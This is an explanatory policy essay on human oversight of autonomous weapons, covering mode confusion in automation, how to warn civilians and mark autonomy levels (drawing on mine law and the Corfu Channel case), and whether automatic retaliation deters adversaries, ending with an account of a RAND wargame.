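The Patriot tactical director's order is an example of mode confusion, an operator's mistaken belief about which mode a system is in or what that mode does. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied the problem in airliner cockpits, explain in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) that older machines changed mode only when an operator told them to, while newer ones also change by themselves, for example when an aircraft reaches a set altitude. The pilot then has to keep track of what both the automation and the aircraft are doing.

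A small mistake about the autopilot's mode probably led an Airbus A320 to hit a mountain near Strasbourg in 1992, killing 87 people. Investigators thought it likely that the crew wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, which at their speed means losing about 800 feet a minute. In the autopilot's other descent mode, the same entry, 33, meant 3,300 feet a minute. Similarly, moving a Patriot launcher to "ready" was a preparation in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode, with a target on the screen, it amounted to firing.

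In an earlier experiment, Sarter and Woods had 20 experienced airline pilots fly a simulator through situations designed to test their knowledge of the automation. The pilots mostly managed routine tasks, but many didn't fully understand what the modes would do in unusual conditions. Showing the mode on a display isn't enough to fix this. In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747 pilots and found that they often failed to check the mode they had selected or to notice when it changed by itself.

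People who only monitor also lose situation awareness, which means they stop noticing and understanding what is around them and anticipating what will happen next. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in 1993 with volunteers who did two tasks by hand while watching an automatic system for faults. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers caught only about a third of its failures. When its reliability switched between high and low, they caught about 80%. They did well in both cases if monitoring was their only task, which it seldom is in a ship's operations room.

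### What happens at higher levels

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combines 18 experiments and provides the broadest evidence on levels. As the degree of automation rose, people and machines together did better at routine work, and workload fell somewhat. But when the automation failed, performance and situation awareness were worse at higher degrees. This harm was most likely when the machine chose an action rather than only analysing information.

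Weapon systems cross that boundary before they reach automatic fire. A system that displays "engage this track" and waits for a human to press the button has already chosen the action. If the result carries over to weapons, crews in semi-automatic mode face much of the same danger as those in automatic mode. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted the computer's label, which fits that pattern. A display that shows the track's speed, height and IFF history without recommending a shot would stay on the safer side of the boundary, but it would also be slower.

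It is uncertain how well the result applies to weapons crews. Many laboratory studies use students who learn a task in a few hours and experience several failures in a session, whereas a weapons crew may train for months and never experience one. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and didn't find it. Expertise may therefore protect well-trained crews, though it would have helped the Patriot crews of 2003 less.

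Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) tested people on a task closer to military work. About 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little experience relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore leave a crew more prone to automation bias than no course.

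### How long it takes to take over

Experiments on automated driving measure how quickly a person can resume control. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds between the car's request and the driver's response. Most of those studies used urgent situations. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers in a simulator take over at their own pace, and the drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds.

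Drivers also need time to regain steady control after putting their hands back on the wheel. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that this took around 35 to 40 seconds. In the earlier example of a raid by fast missiles, a ship's last useful launch came after about 21 seconds. Some of those drivers would not yet have responded by then, and nearly all would still have been recovering.

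These times can't simply be copied into a weapon design, because a weapons operator's job differs from a driver's. A driver can look at the road and see most of what matters, but a Patriot operator has to work out where a track came from and why the computer labelled it as it did, which probably takes longer. But operators work in teams and usually have some warning that a raid is likely.

The driving studies also mostly measure responses to an alarm. In the Tornado case, the computer never prompted the crew to intervene, because the track met all its criteria. When a system gives a wrong answer without indicating any uncertainty, the crew has to notice the error unprompted, and takeover times don't measure that.

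### Should the level vary?

Some researchers argue that varying the level keeps operators engaged. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy found in 1996 that volunteers who returned to manual control for ten minutes mid-session were better at catching the automation's failures afterwards. But each change of level also gives operators another chance to misread the mode, and the pilots Sarter and Woods studied had the most trouble with changes they hadn't made themselves.

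Changing the level of autonomy can help operators catch the automation's errors, but each change also risks a mode error. Suppose a hypothetical weapon's automation makes one error in every 50 watches that will cause an accident unless the operators catch it. They catch 40% of these errors if the level never changes, but 60% if they sometimes work by hand. Varying the level then prevents 0.004 accidents per watch (0.02 × 0.2). If each change carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mode error that causes an accident, four changes per watch cancel the benefit. Two changes would still reduce accidents overall, but ten would cause more than twice as many as they prevent. Nobody has published figures like these for a real weapon, but a force could estimate them from simulator records.

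Several trials had one person supervise multiple uncrewed vehicles. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser, 2009), volunteers on a simulated reconnaissance mission identified targets from the air, planned routes for ground vehicles, answered messages and watched a map for changes. Automatic target recognition was off in one condition and always on in another. In the third, the computer switched it on only when the volunteer began to miss changes on the map. Compared with no automatic recognition, both constant and adaptive recognition improved situation awareness and reduced workload. Adaptive recognition reduced workload more than constant recognition did, and also did more to help volunteers spot changes.

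*Adaptable and Adaptive Automation for Supervisory Control of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues, 2012) compared adaptive automation with a version that operators adjusted themselves. Operators had more work when they set the level themselves, but they noticed more changes and were more confident in their decisions. Gloria Calhoun argued for letting operators set the level in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (2022).

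These trials support some variation over a constant high level, and they show a modest advantage for operator control when people have attention to spare. They are much weaker evidence about firing, because the automation in them mostly recognised images and a volunteer lost only a few points from an ill-timed switch. A similar switch in a weapon could launch a missile before anyone noticed the change. A cautious reading is that a computer may take over sorting images or planning routes when an operator is overloaded, but a person should make any change that lets the weapon fire by itself, preferably before the engagement starts.

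### Displays, alerts and training

A mode label in the corner of a screen is easy to overlook, so a display should also show what the operator's next action will do. At Karbala, the control that returned a launcher to "ready" could have carried a warning that the launcher would fire at once. The FAA's *Automation*, a set of design rules from the American aviation regulator, requires systems to inform users when they select a potentially unsafe mode and when the automation fails or degrades. On the Gettysburg, a prominent warning that IFF had failed might have made the crew doubt that the "unknown" aircraft were enemies.

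After the Vincennes incident, Crowe asked the Navy to consider showing on the ship's large display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so that operators would not have to work it out from a series of numbers. A display could also keep an aircraft's old track number beside the new one for a few minutes, so that a captain who asked about 4474 would see that the aircraft now had a different number.

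An alert should come before a change of level, early enough for the operator to understand the situation as well as react. In a 2013 driving simulator study by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds' warning acted faster than those given seven, but generally made worse decisions. A weapon that is about to return control to the operator could display the track's recent history and the reason for the handover, and hold fire until the operator confirms the new mode. Holding fire is dangerous during a missile raid, which is another reason to settle the mode beforehand. If there are too many alerts, crews learn to dismiss them.

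Training has to cover each mode and the changes between them, including unexpected ones. The Defense Science Board's full report, as quoted by Hawley, called for complex scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Such a scenario might give the crew a false missile track, a friendly aircraft whose IFF has failed, or a battery that another shift has left in automatic mode. Instructors would mark the crew on whether they questioned the computer as well as on how quickly they completed the drill.

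The Army changed its training after 2003 and now teaches operators to question the computer's classification. But when Hawley wrote in 2017, courses were hardly longer, soldiers still moved on before they became proficient, and mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests when events didn't go as planned. An army that can't keep crews in the job long enough to master every mode would do better to give them fewer modes.

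## How can outsiders be told how a weapon will behave?

Even a crew that has trained on a weapon for months may misread its mode. Outsiders such as fishermen, airline pilots and foreign captains have had no training on it and can't see its display, so they depend on what they can observe and on whatever notice the force using the weapon gives them.

### Who receives a warning

Paint, flags and lights need no receiver, so they reach everyone who can see the weapon, but only at short range. The smallest letter a person with normal eyesight can read spans a twelfth of a degree, so letters 30 cm high become legible at about 200 metres. Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat fires on any craft within 500 metres and has a warning painted on its hull in letters of that size. By the time a fisherman can read it, he is 300 metres inside the zone. Even in good light, the letters would have to be about 73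 cm high to be legible from the edge of the zone. A lamp is visible from much further away, but people have to know beforehand what it means.

Larger ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and airliners use a similar system called ADS-B. An AIS signal typically reaches ships 30 or 40 km away and can include the vessel's status, such as "unable to manoeuvre". But international rules require AIS mainly on passenger ships and on vessels of 300 tons or more that travel abroad, and many fishing boats have no receiver.

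A spoken warning can address one particular ship or aircraft, and its crew can answer if they hear the warning and realise it is meant for them. In 1987 the United States asked aircraft over the Persian Gulf to listen on the distress frequencies. The next year, the cruiser USS Vincennes sent ten radio warnings before it shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Seven went out on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive. The other three used the civilian distress frequency but addressed an unidentified aircraft by details such as its speed and course, and the pilots may not have realised that this meant them.

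On land, signs and fences warn people on foot who have no radio. They suit a minefield or a sentry gun, but not a weapon that moves.

Governments also send navigational warnings to ships by radio and satellite, and aviation authorities issue notices to pilots. These can announce a danger area days ahead, which gives a shipping company time to plan another route. Tanker crews receive the navigational warnings, but people in open boats seldom do.

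Published declarations reach governments, lawyers and insurers. In October 2008 the Department of the Navy (2008) announced in the US government's official gazette that four uncrewed surface vessels, listed by hull number, could not fully comply with the international collision rules. The stated purpose was "to warn mariners", but few mariners read the gazette, and the rule had been in effect since June. To warn those nearby, a navy operating armed drone boats off a fishing coast would need lights and loudspeakers for small craft, AIS signals for freighters, and probably visits to the harbours.

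### A century of announcing mines

Mines have the longest record of any weapon that acts unattended. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) note that many mines would count as autonomous if "selecting" a target merely means being triggered by something.

In 1907, states agreed on rules for announcing sea mines. Mines left from the Russo-Japanese War had kept sinking boats off China after the fighting ended, and the Chinese delegation put the dead at 500 to 600. The treaty, Hague Convention VIII, covers contact mines, which explode when a hull touches them. In the text published by the U.S. State Department, an unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. If a country at war stops watching an anchored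 minefield, it must notify shipowners and other governments of the danger zone, but only "as soon as military exigencies permit". A neutral country that mines its own coast must give notice in advance.

The exception for military needs lets the navy that laid the mines decide when to warn others, and it may want the mines to be a surprise. The convention also applies only if every country in the war has joined it. According to the legal study *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never strictly applied in a war since 1907, and it doesn't cover modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure. Even so, the study concludes that the convention has influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that come from states' practice and bind them.

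The leading case on the duty to warn arose in peacetime. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters. By Britain's count, 44 people died and 42 were injured. The British navy had swept the channel in 1944, announced a safe route that November, and found nothing in further checks early in 1945. The announcement was true when made, but somebody later laid new mines. Three weeks after the explosions, minesweepers cut 22 of them loose.

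The International Court of Justice (1949) could not establish who had laid the mines. Britain suspected two Yugoslav ships acting with Albania's help, but the court found the evidence too weak. According to the court's summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the court still held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5, because Albania must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016), from New York University's Institute for International Law and Justice, reprints the passage in which the court says Albania should have notified shipping in general and warned the approaching warships. The judges based this duty on principles that included "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war", rather than on the 1907 convention, which applies in wartime.

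The duty therefore didn't depend on who owned the mines or how they worked. By the same reasoning, a government that knows an armed drone boat is loose in its waters should warn shipping even if the boat belongs to another country. In 1986 the court applied the duty to a state that had laid mines itself, finding that the United States had broken customary law by not disclosing its mines off Nicaragua's ports.

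States still don't reliably meet even the old technical standard. In 2022 Turkish and Romanian teams destroyed mines drifting in the Black Sea, and that September another drifting mine damaged a Romanian minesweeper. The mine had probably broken loose from an anchor, in which case the standard required it to have become harmless.

### Signs and expiry dates on land

The main rules on notice for land mines are in *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). UNODA, the UN disarmament office, summarises one rule as allowing mines that don't destroy and deactivate themselves only inside fenced, monitored and marked areas, though the rule itself concerns anti-personnel mines. The protocol also requires effective advance warning of mines that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit".

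The protocol's technical annex describes a standard sign, a red or orange triangle or square with a yellow reflective border. It should carry the word "mines" in one of the convention's six official languages and in the local language. The signs must be close enough together for a civilian approaching from any side to see one.

Soldiers who scatter mines from aircraft or by artillery can't fence the area in advance, so the protocol limits how long these remotely delivered mines stay dangerous. Of every 1,000 anti-personnel mines that become active, at most 100 may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. A backup, typically a battery that runs down, must then disable enough of the rest that at most one of the original 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

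A farmer still couldn't assume the field was safe on day 121. If each mine has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of still working, a field of 1,000 has about a 63% chance of containing at least one live mine (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Up to 99 others may remain with their explosive intact, and the farmer can't tell by looking which mine is live.

These figures are also design requirements, and mines may perform worse in the field. The US Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that American forces had used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, before the protocol's limits existed. A contractor clearing part of Kuwait found well over a thousand that had not exploded. That is about 1% of the total, well within the later 10% limit, but enough to keep land dangerous. The count also excludes the rest of the country.

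Nobody inspects compliance with the protocol. Its parties are supposed to report on their own compliance once a year, but many don't. In Ukraine, people have found small scatterable "butterfly" mines, one version of which has no self-destruct mechanism. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. This made the protocol more important, because all five are still bound by its weaker rules.

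A minefield sign can be simple because a mine stays in one place and always does the same thing. People who read the word "mines" know to keep out. An armed patrol boat moves, has several modes, and may respond to a trawler differently from one day to the next.

### Marking the autonomy level

In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing for CNAS, proposed that militaries mark autonomous systems to show adversaries each system's level of autonomy. They suggested paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts. Militaries already signal to each other in similar ways. For example, a fighter pilot may tip a wing to show another pilot the missiles underneath.

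Outsiders can see missiles under a wing, but they can't see how software will make a weapon behave. A military would have to add a marking to show this, and could add a false one. Horowitz and Scharre mention the alternative of reserving certain types of craft for certain behaviour, much as only some aircraft can carry nuclear weapons. Outsiders would then only need to recognise the type, but a navy would lose some flexibility because it couldn't use one type of boat for different roles.

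Horowitz and Scharre themselves doubt that levels of autonomy are clear enough to signal, especially for systems with several modes. They point out that operators have misunderstood their own systems, and that outsiders would find them much harder to understand. They warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be "equally or more dangerous than ambiguity". The Patriot shootdown at Karbala supports this concern, because an officer at the battalion's own command post lost track of a battery's mode. A passing pilot would be even less likely to identify the mode correctly from a coloured light.

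A marking can also become false in minutes, as when a boat correctly marked "remotely piloted" loses contact with its pilot and begins operating autonomously. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, which describes a workshop on a later CNAS draft, predicts that many remotely piloted craft will rely on their own software once an enemy disrupts communications. It also explains that the project covered all uncrewed craft partly because outsiders can't see from a distance whether software or a remote pilot is in control.

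The finished study, *Autonomy and International Stability* (CNAS, 2024) by the retired US submarine officer Thomas Shugart, puts more emphasis on what others can observe, such as lights, markings, movements and broadcasts. It recommends standard signals for uncrewed craft and working radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft can reach them.

Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, notes that a 2014 agreement between the United States and China on encounters at sea and in the air seems to exclude uncrewed warships. The agreement's communication rules also rely on radio equipment that such vessels may lack. He adds that the lights, shapes and sound signals in the international collision rules will need to change.

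Either the United States or China could suspend most of Shugart's measures whenever it wanted. This would make an agreement easier to sign, but a ship's officer who relied on the signals would need to hear about a suspension immediately. In Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, Shugart argues that the United States should publish clear rules even if China doesn't follow them. He thinks the United States would give up little by doing so, because it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. The case for publishing is even stronger for civilians, because knowing one navy's rules helps them whether or not another navy has any.

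### A sign that control has been lost

Shugart also proposes a way to announce that an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control. Civilian craft already have similar signals. A ship that can't manoeuvre as the collision rules require shows two red lights, one above the other, at night or two black balls by day. In the United States, an uncrewed aircraft that loses its control link can transmit the transponder code 7400, so that controllers can keep other traffic away. Controllers also need to know where the aircraft will go next. In *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, NASA researchers Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues tested procedures for this in simulated airspace.

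An armed boat can detect that its radio link has failed, so it could switch on such a sign by itself. It may not be able to detect faulty software or a false position. In those cases a person has to notice the strange behaviour and warn others through a separate channel, such as a navigational warning.

"Control lost" is also ambiguous on a weapon, because the boat might be drifting with its gun locked or continuing its attack. The warning should include the fallback state, for example "link lost, weapon locked, returning to port". A navy may hesitate to broadcast this, since it would tell an enemy that the jamming had worked.

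### Uncrewed ships and self-driving cars

Civilian shipping has no settled way to mark vessels without crews. When a crewed ship meets one, the officer on watch has no counterpart on the other bridge, and the remote operator may receive information late, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. Maritime Professional's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* reports that the U.S. Coast Guard strongly recommends that operators notify the Captain of the Port, its officer responsible for the area, before they start operating. The Coast Guard also acknowledges in *Oversight of Unmanned Autonomous and Remote Control Operations* that no specific rules cover autonomous technology on vessels outside its inspection system, although the navigation rules still apply.

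The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous ships. In June 2025 its safety committee planned a voluntary version for May 2026 and a mandatory one for adoption by July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032. The code is for cargo ships, so even the mandatory version would not cover armed drone boats.

Carmakers have gone further with markings. In December 2023 Mercedes-Benz announced approval for turquoise lamps that light up when one of its cars is driving itself. California approved them for test cars, and Nevada for production cars from the 2026 model year. Mercedes argued that the lamps would help other road users and let police see that a driver was allowed to look away from the road. The level of automation matters to an officer deciding whether to stop a driver who is watching a film, but a pedestrian mainly wants to know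 whether the car will stop.

Many people want such labels. In a British survey by Jack Stilgoe and colleagues, 87% of about 4,800 people agreed that it must be clear to other road users when a vehicle is driving itself, compared with 44% of the experts surveyed.

Experiments show less clearly what labels do. At Stanford in 2016, Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume that looked like an empty car seat. People mostly treated the apparently driverless car like any other, except when it behaved oddly at a crossing. In a Dutch field test in 2022, Shubham Soni and colleagues found that people who had heard good things about automated cars pulled out into smaller gaps in front of a recognisable one. In a simulator study by Anees Ahamed Kaleefathullah and colleagues, pedestrians learned to trust a signal that a car would give way. When the signal later came on but the car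 didn't slow down, some stepped out anyway.

The effect of a label thus seems to depend on what people already believe about the thing it describes. Fishermen who think that armed robots never shoot at civilians may come closer to a marked boat. Others who expect it to shoot at everyone may suddenly turn away at full speed, which software or a nervous operator could mistake for hostile behaviour. None of these studies involved weapons, so they can't show which reaction would be more common.

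### What should the sign say?

A fisherman who sees the word "autonomous" on a patrol boat cannot tell from it how far away to stay. The word could describe a boat that steers itself but needs approval to fire, or one that chooses its own targets. He would know what distance to keep, and why, if the boat were marked "Will fire on craft that come within 500 metres".

Navies already give outsiders notice by stating what distance to keep. In American waters, boats must slow to the minimum safe speed within 500 yards of a large US naval vessel and need permission to come within 100 yards. In May 2020 the US Navy warned mariners in the Gulf region that it might treat vessels closer than 100 metres as a threat. Neither notice specifies the mode of the ship's guns, which a skipper who keeps his distance doesn't need to know.

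A warning has to arrive early enough for people to obey it. Suppose a skipper approaching a patrol boat must stay 500 metres away from it, and needs two minutes to understand the warning and change course. At 10 knots he travels about 600 metres in that time, so he needs the warning at least 1.1 km from the patrol boat. At 30 knots he travels about 1,850 metres and needs it at about 2.4 km. Painted warnings are useless at either distance, so the patrol boat would need lights, a loud siren or radio.

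These figures assume that the patrol boat stays still. If it moves, the 500-metre circle moves with it and may pass over a fisherman who has stopped to haul in his nets. The designer should therefore program the boat to keep its distance from stationary craft, and to hold fire if its own movement brought it too close.

A notice that describes a weapon's behaviour can also remain true when the mode changes. For example, "May fire on craft within 500 metres" is accurate whether a sailor or a computer decides to fire. A notice that states the level of autonomy would need changing each time, and an outdated one could mislead people.

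The level of autonomy does matter to civilians in one respect, because they need to know whether anyone will notice a call for help. A skipper with a broken engine can use the radio or wave a shirt if a person is watching, but these signals may not help if the armed boat is operating alone. A useful notice might read: "Armed, no crew. May fire on craft within 500 metres. Stay 2 km away. If you cannot, stop your engine and call on channel 16." The notice must not tell people to call if nobody can answer on that channel.

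The weapon also has to behave as described in the notice. If its software treats a stopped boat as suspicious, a fisherman who follows the notice's instruction to stop puts himself in danger. The operators would need to check that the notice is still accurate after every software update that changes when the weapon fires.

A weapon's criteria for firing may combine speed, course, size and radio identity. A full list would be hard to read and would help an enemy avoid meeting them. A government could instead publish a simpler promise, for example that an armed boat will never fire first on any craft more than 2 km away. Civilians would then know what distance to keep, and the government would not have to disclose how the boat chooses among closer craft.

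Permanent warnings can lose their effect. If the boat displays the same sign every day and never fires, fishermen may start to ignore it. A light that comes on only in automatic mode would be a better reminder of danger, but it would show an adversary when the boat is in that mode. Knowing the boat's level of autonomy may also be useful to other navies, because it affects whether they interpret a shot as a human decision or a machine's mistake.

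### Objections

A warning can reveal a weapon's position. A lamp or AIS signal that helps a fisherman avoid a patrol boat also helps an enemy find it. The navy could hide the boat by announcing a larger danger area, but this would close much more water. The 500-metre circle covers about 0.8 square kilometres, while a square danger area 20 km on each side covers 400, or about 500 times as much. Hague Convention VIII made a similar compromise for minefields by requiring notice of danger zones but not of each mine's position during the war.

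People may also misread a sign. Few can judge 500 metres accurately across open water, especially at night, and a foreign crew may not know the language or what the colours mean. Standard symbols help only after people have learned them, which is a reason to adapt existing lights and signs before inventing new ones.

Notices also shift part of the burden of safety to civilians. A 500-metre zone is 1 km wide, so one boat in the middle of a strait of that width closes it. If the boat patrolled at 5 knots, its zone would cover about 10 square kilometres of sea in an hour. Fishermen would have to leave those waters or take the risk, and they may have nowhere else to fish. For minefields that don't expire, Amended Protocol II puts more of the burden on the military, which has to build a fence and keep watch over it. A navy could do something similar by sending a crewed boat to guide fishermen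 around the zone.

A warning doesn't make an unlawful attack lawful, either. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone, and on 1 May its embassy in Washington used American newspapers to warn travellers that they sailed there at their own risk. Six days later a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania, killing about 1,200 people. The US government replied that no warning of an unlawful and inhumane act "can possibly be accepted as an excuse or palliation for that act".

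The same applies to a fisherman whose engine fails and who drifts to within 400 metres of the patrol boat. He may have read and understood the sign, but he is still a civilian, and his distance from the boat doesn't make him a lawful target. Either the software or a person watching has to recognise this and hold fire.

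## What does announcing the level do to an adversary?

A fisherman who reads the warning on a patrol boat wants to stay out of its way, but an enemy captain may want to sink the boat, drive it off or find out how close he can get. To him, an announcement that the boat fires without waiting for a human is a threat, which can backfire by leading him to destroy the boat before it can fire. An announcement that a human decides on every shot is closer to a reassurance, which can backfire by convincing him that nobody will dare to answer an attack.

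### Machines are cheaper to attack

Crewed ships deter attacks partly because an attack could kill people on board. The economist Thomas Schelling made the same point about the small American garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War. It couldn't have stopped a Soviet army, but an American president would have found the deaths of its soldiers very hard to ignore. An uncrewed boat lacks this protection. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because, he said, killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

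In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg put national-security professionals through a simulated crisis in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Those who lost the drone escalated less. Such restraint lowers the risk of war, but it also gives an adversary reason to think that shooting at drones will bring little retaliation.

A government could try to deter attacks on its autonomous ship by declaring that the ship will fire back if fired on. A crew or a remote operator could also fire back, so the declaration adds to deterrence only because no human decides at that moment, and the attacker can't hope that someone will hesitate.

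### Giving up the choice

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains why giving up the ability to back down can make a threat more believable. People often doubt a threat that would hurt whoever carried it out, but they may believe it if that person no longer has a choice. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight. If two drivers race towards each other and one visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Automatic return fire is meant to make the threat of retaliation believable in the same way.

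Some invented numbers show how much belief the threat needs. Suppose the enemy captain values sinking the boat at 10 points and would lose 25 if it fired back. Attacking makes sense to him only if the chance of return fire is below 40% (10 ÷ 25). If he thinks human commanders would order return fire 30% of the time, he attacks. If he is sure that the boat fires back automatically and that this works 95% of the time, he doesn't. In between, the chance he has to consider is:

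Chance of return fire = 0.30 + 0.65 × his confidence that the response is automatic

This chance passes 40% once his confidence is above about 15%, so even a captain who mostly doubts the declaration would hold back. But if sinking the boat is worth 20 points to him, the chance has to pass 80% before he holds back, which requires a confidence of about 77%. The declaration is therefore more useful against casual harassment than against an enemy who badly wants to sink the boat.

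Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested a nuclear version of the argument in survey experiments published in 2025. They presented British members of parliament and two samples of the British public with a crisis in which Russia invaded Estonia. The results supported the idea that a nuclear threat is more credible, and more likely to make people back down, if an automated system would carry it out. This is the most direct evidence here for Schelling's reasoning, but survey respondents usually accept what the questionnaire tells them about the weapon. A real government would have to decide whether to believe the announcement, and would suffer if it guessed wrong. A single patrol boat is also a much smaller threat than a nuclear launch.

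A leader who makes this commitment gives up the freedom that Trump used in 2019. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that leaders usually avoid tying their own hands because they want to control escalation themselves. He thinks nuclear-armed states are more likely to take dangerous risks with AI if they doubt that their own weapons would survive a first strike. The states most tempted by automatic retaliation may therefore be those that doubt this most, which also have the most to fear from a false alarm. Horowitz stresses that the use of AI in nuclear forces is too recent to test such claims. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, similarly sees a lot of hype about AI's effect on deterrence, especially within the AI industry.

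### What the threat depends on

A threat can't deter an adversary who has never heard of it. The Soviet Union reportedly built a system called Perimeter to ensure it could retaliate even if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. Horowitz writes that, in most accounts, Perimeter would alert the General Staff after detecting an attack and wait for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order to strike the United States. People still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

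Moscow kept its Perimeter retaliation system secret, so it can have done little to deter Washington. Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed people involved with it for *Wired* in 2009, reported that it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. If they were sure of retaliation, they would feel less pressure to launch their missiles on an uncertain warning. This is a reason to build an automatic response but not to announce it, because the benefit doesn't depend on the enemy knowing about it.

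An adversary who has heard the threat also has to believe it. He can't see the boat's software, and he may suspect that its owner has kept an override, as a careful owner would. An override weakens the commitment, because a president who can stop the boat from firing back can still back down. If the boat returns fire within two seconds, before anyone could use the override, it weakens the commitment less but also provides little safety.

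Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, warns that one side may be unable to predict when its own autonomous weapons would fire first, especially when they face another side's. He compares this to trading programs that have allegedly triggered each other and crashed a market before people understood what was happening. A government could therefore sincerely promise that its boats only return fire and be wrong.

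The threat must also leave the adversary a way to avoid the response. On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter over the Black Sea dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone, flew in front of it and then hit it, causing the loss of the drone. Shugart notes that this behaviour would have violated the two countries' agreement on incidents at sea if the drone had been crewed. A drone that responds only to gunfire would have done nothing, and an enemy who knew the rule could keep harassing it without shooting. A drone that responds to any collision would treat an accident as an attack. In 2001, for example, nobody fired when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot.

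To avoid the response, an adversary must also be able to end an exchange that has started. In a 2020 commentary for the US research organisation RAND, *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, Burgess Laird describes a force that slows its attacks to show restraint or make room for talks. Autonomous weapons programmed to exploit every advantage might treat this as an opening and attack harder. They might also misclassify a show of resolve as preparation for an attack. A declaration that the boat will fire back should therefore state when the boat will stop firing.

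Finally, the boat mustn't fire when nobody has attacked it. Suppose a navy has 50 of these boats and each meets four foreign ships or aircraft a day, for a total of 73,000 encounters a year. If the software mistakes one harmless encounter in 100,000 for an attack, the expected number of wrongful shots is 0.73 a year, and the chance of at least one is about 52%. The error rate would probably rise in a crisis, when ships come closer and behave more strangely.

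In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be a malfunction and told his superiors so. If the response had been fully automatic, nobody could have done that. The political scientist James Johnson argues that AI would be fundamentally destabilising if it replaced human critical thinking, empathy and intuition in strategic decisions. His argument is much stronger for a nuclear launch than for one boat's gun, but a shot from that gun could start a crisis in which leaders face larger decisions.

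Deterrence theory has always required that an adversary know of a threat, believe it and be able to avoid it. Applying these conditions to an automatic boat reveals most of its problems as a deterrent, so the argument in *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that existing theories no longer apply seems too strong. The difference now is that software may have to interpret the adversary's response.

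### The RAND wargame

Two groups have run games in which players faced a crisis involving large numbers of autonomous weapons. The first, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, was set in a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had many autonomous systems. The players could choose how much their systems did on their own, and used these settings to signal resolve and commitment.

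The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, gives a move-by-move account. China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States replied with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI system for advising commanders. The attack had little effect because the carrier wasn't modern enough to depend on the system.

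Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their warships' missile defences to fully autonomous operation as part of this show of strength, and China only watched.

China next tried a limited blockade. Its AI sent one destroyer to close one Japanese port, and the American players could not see the point of it. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. The allies sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of the uncrewed ones. Japan and the United States judged this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.

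China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets near the islands. The fleets suffered damage and casualties, then withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

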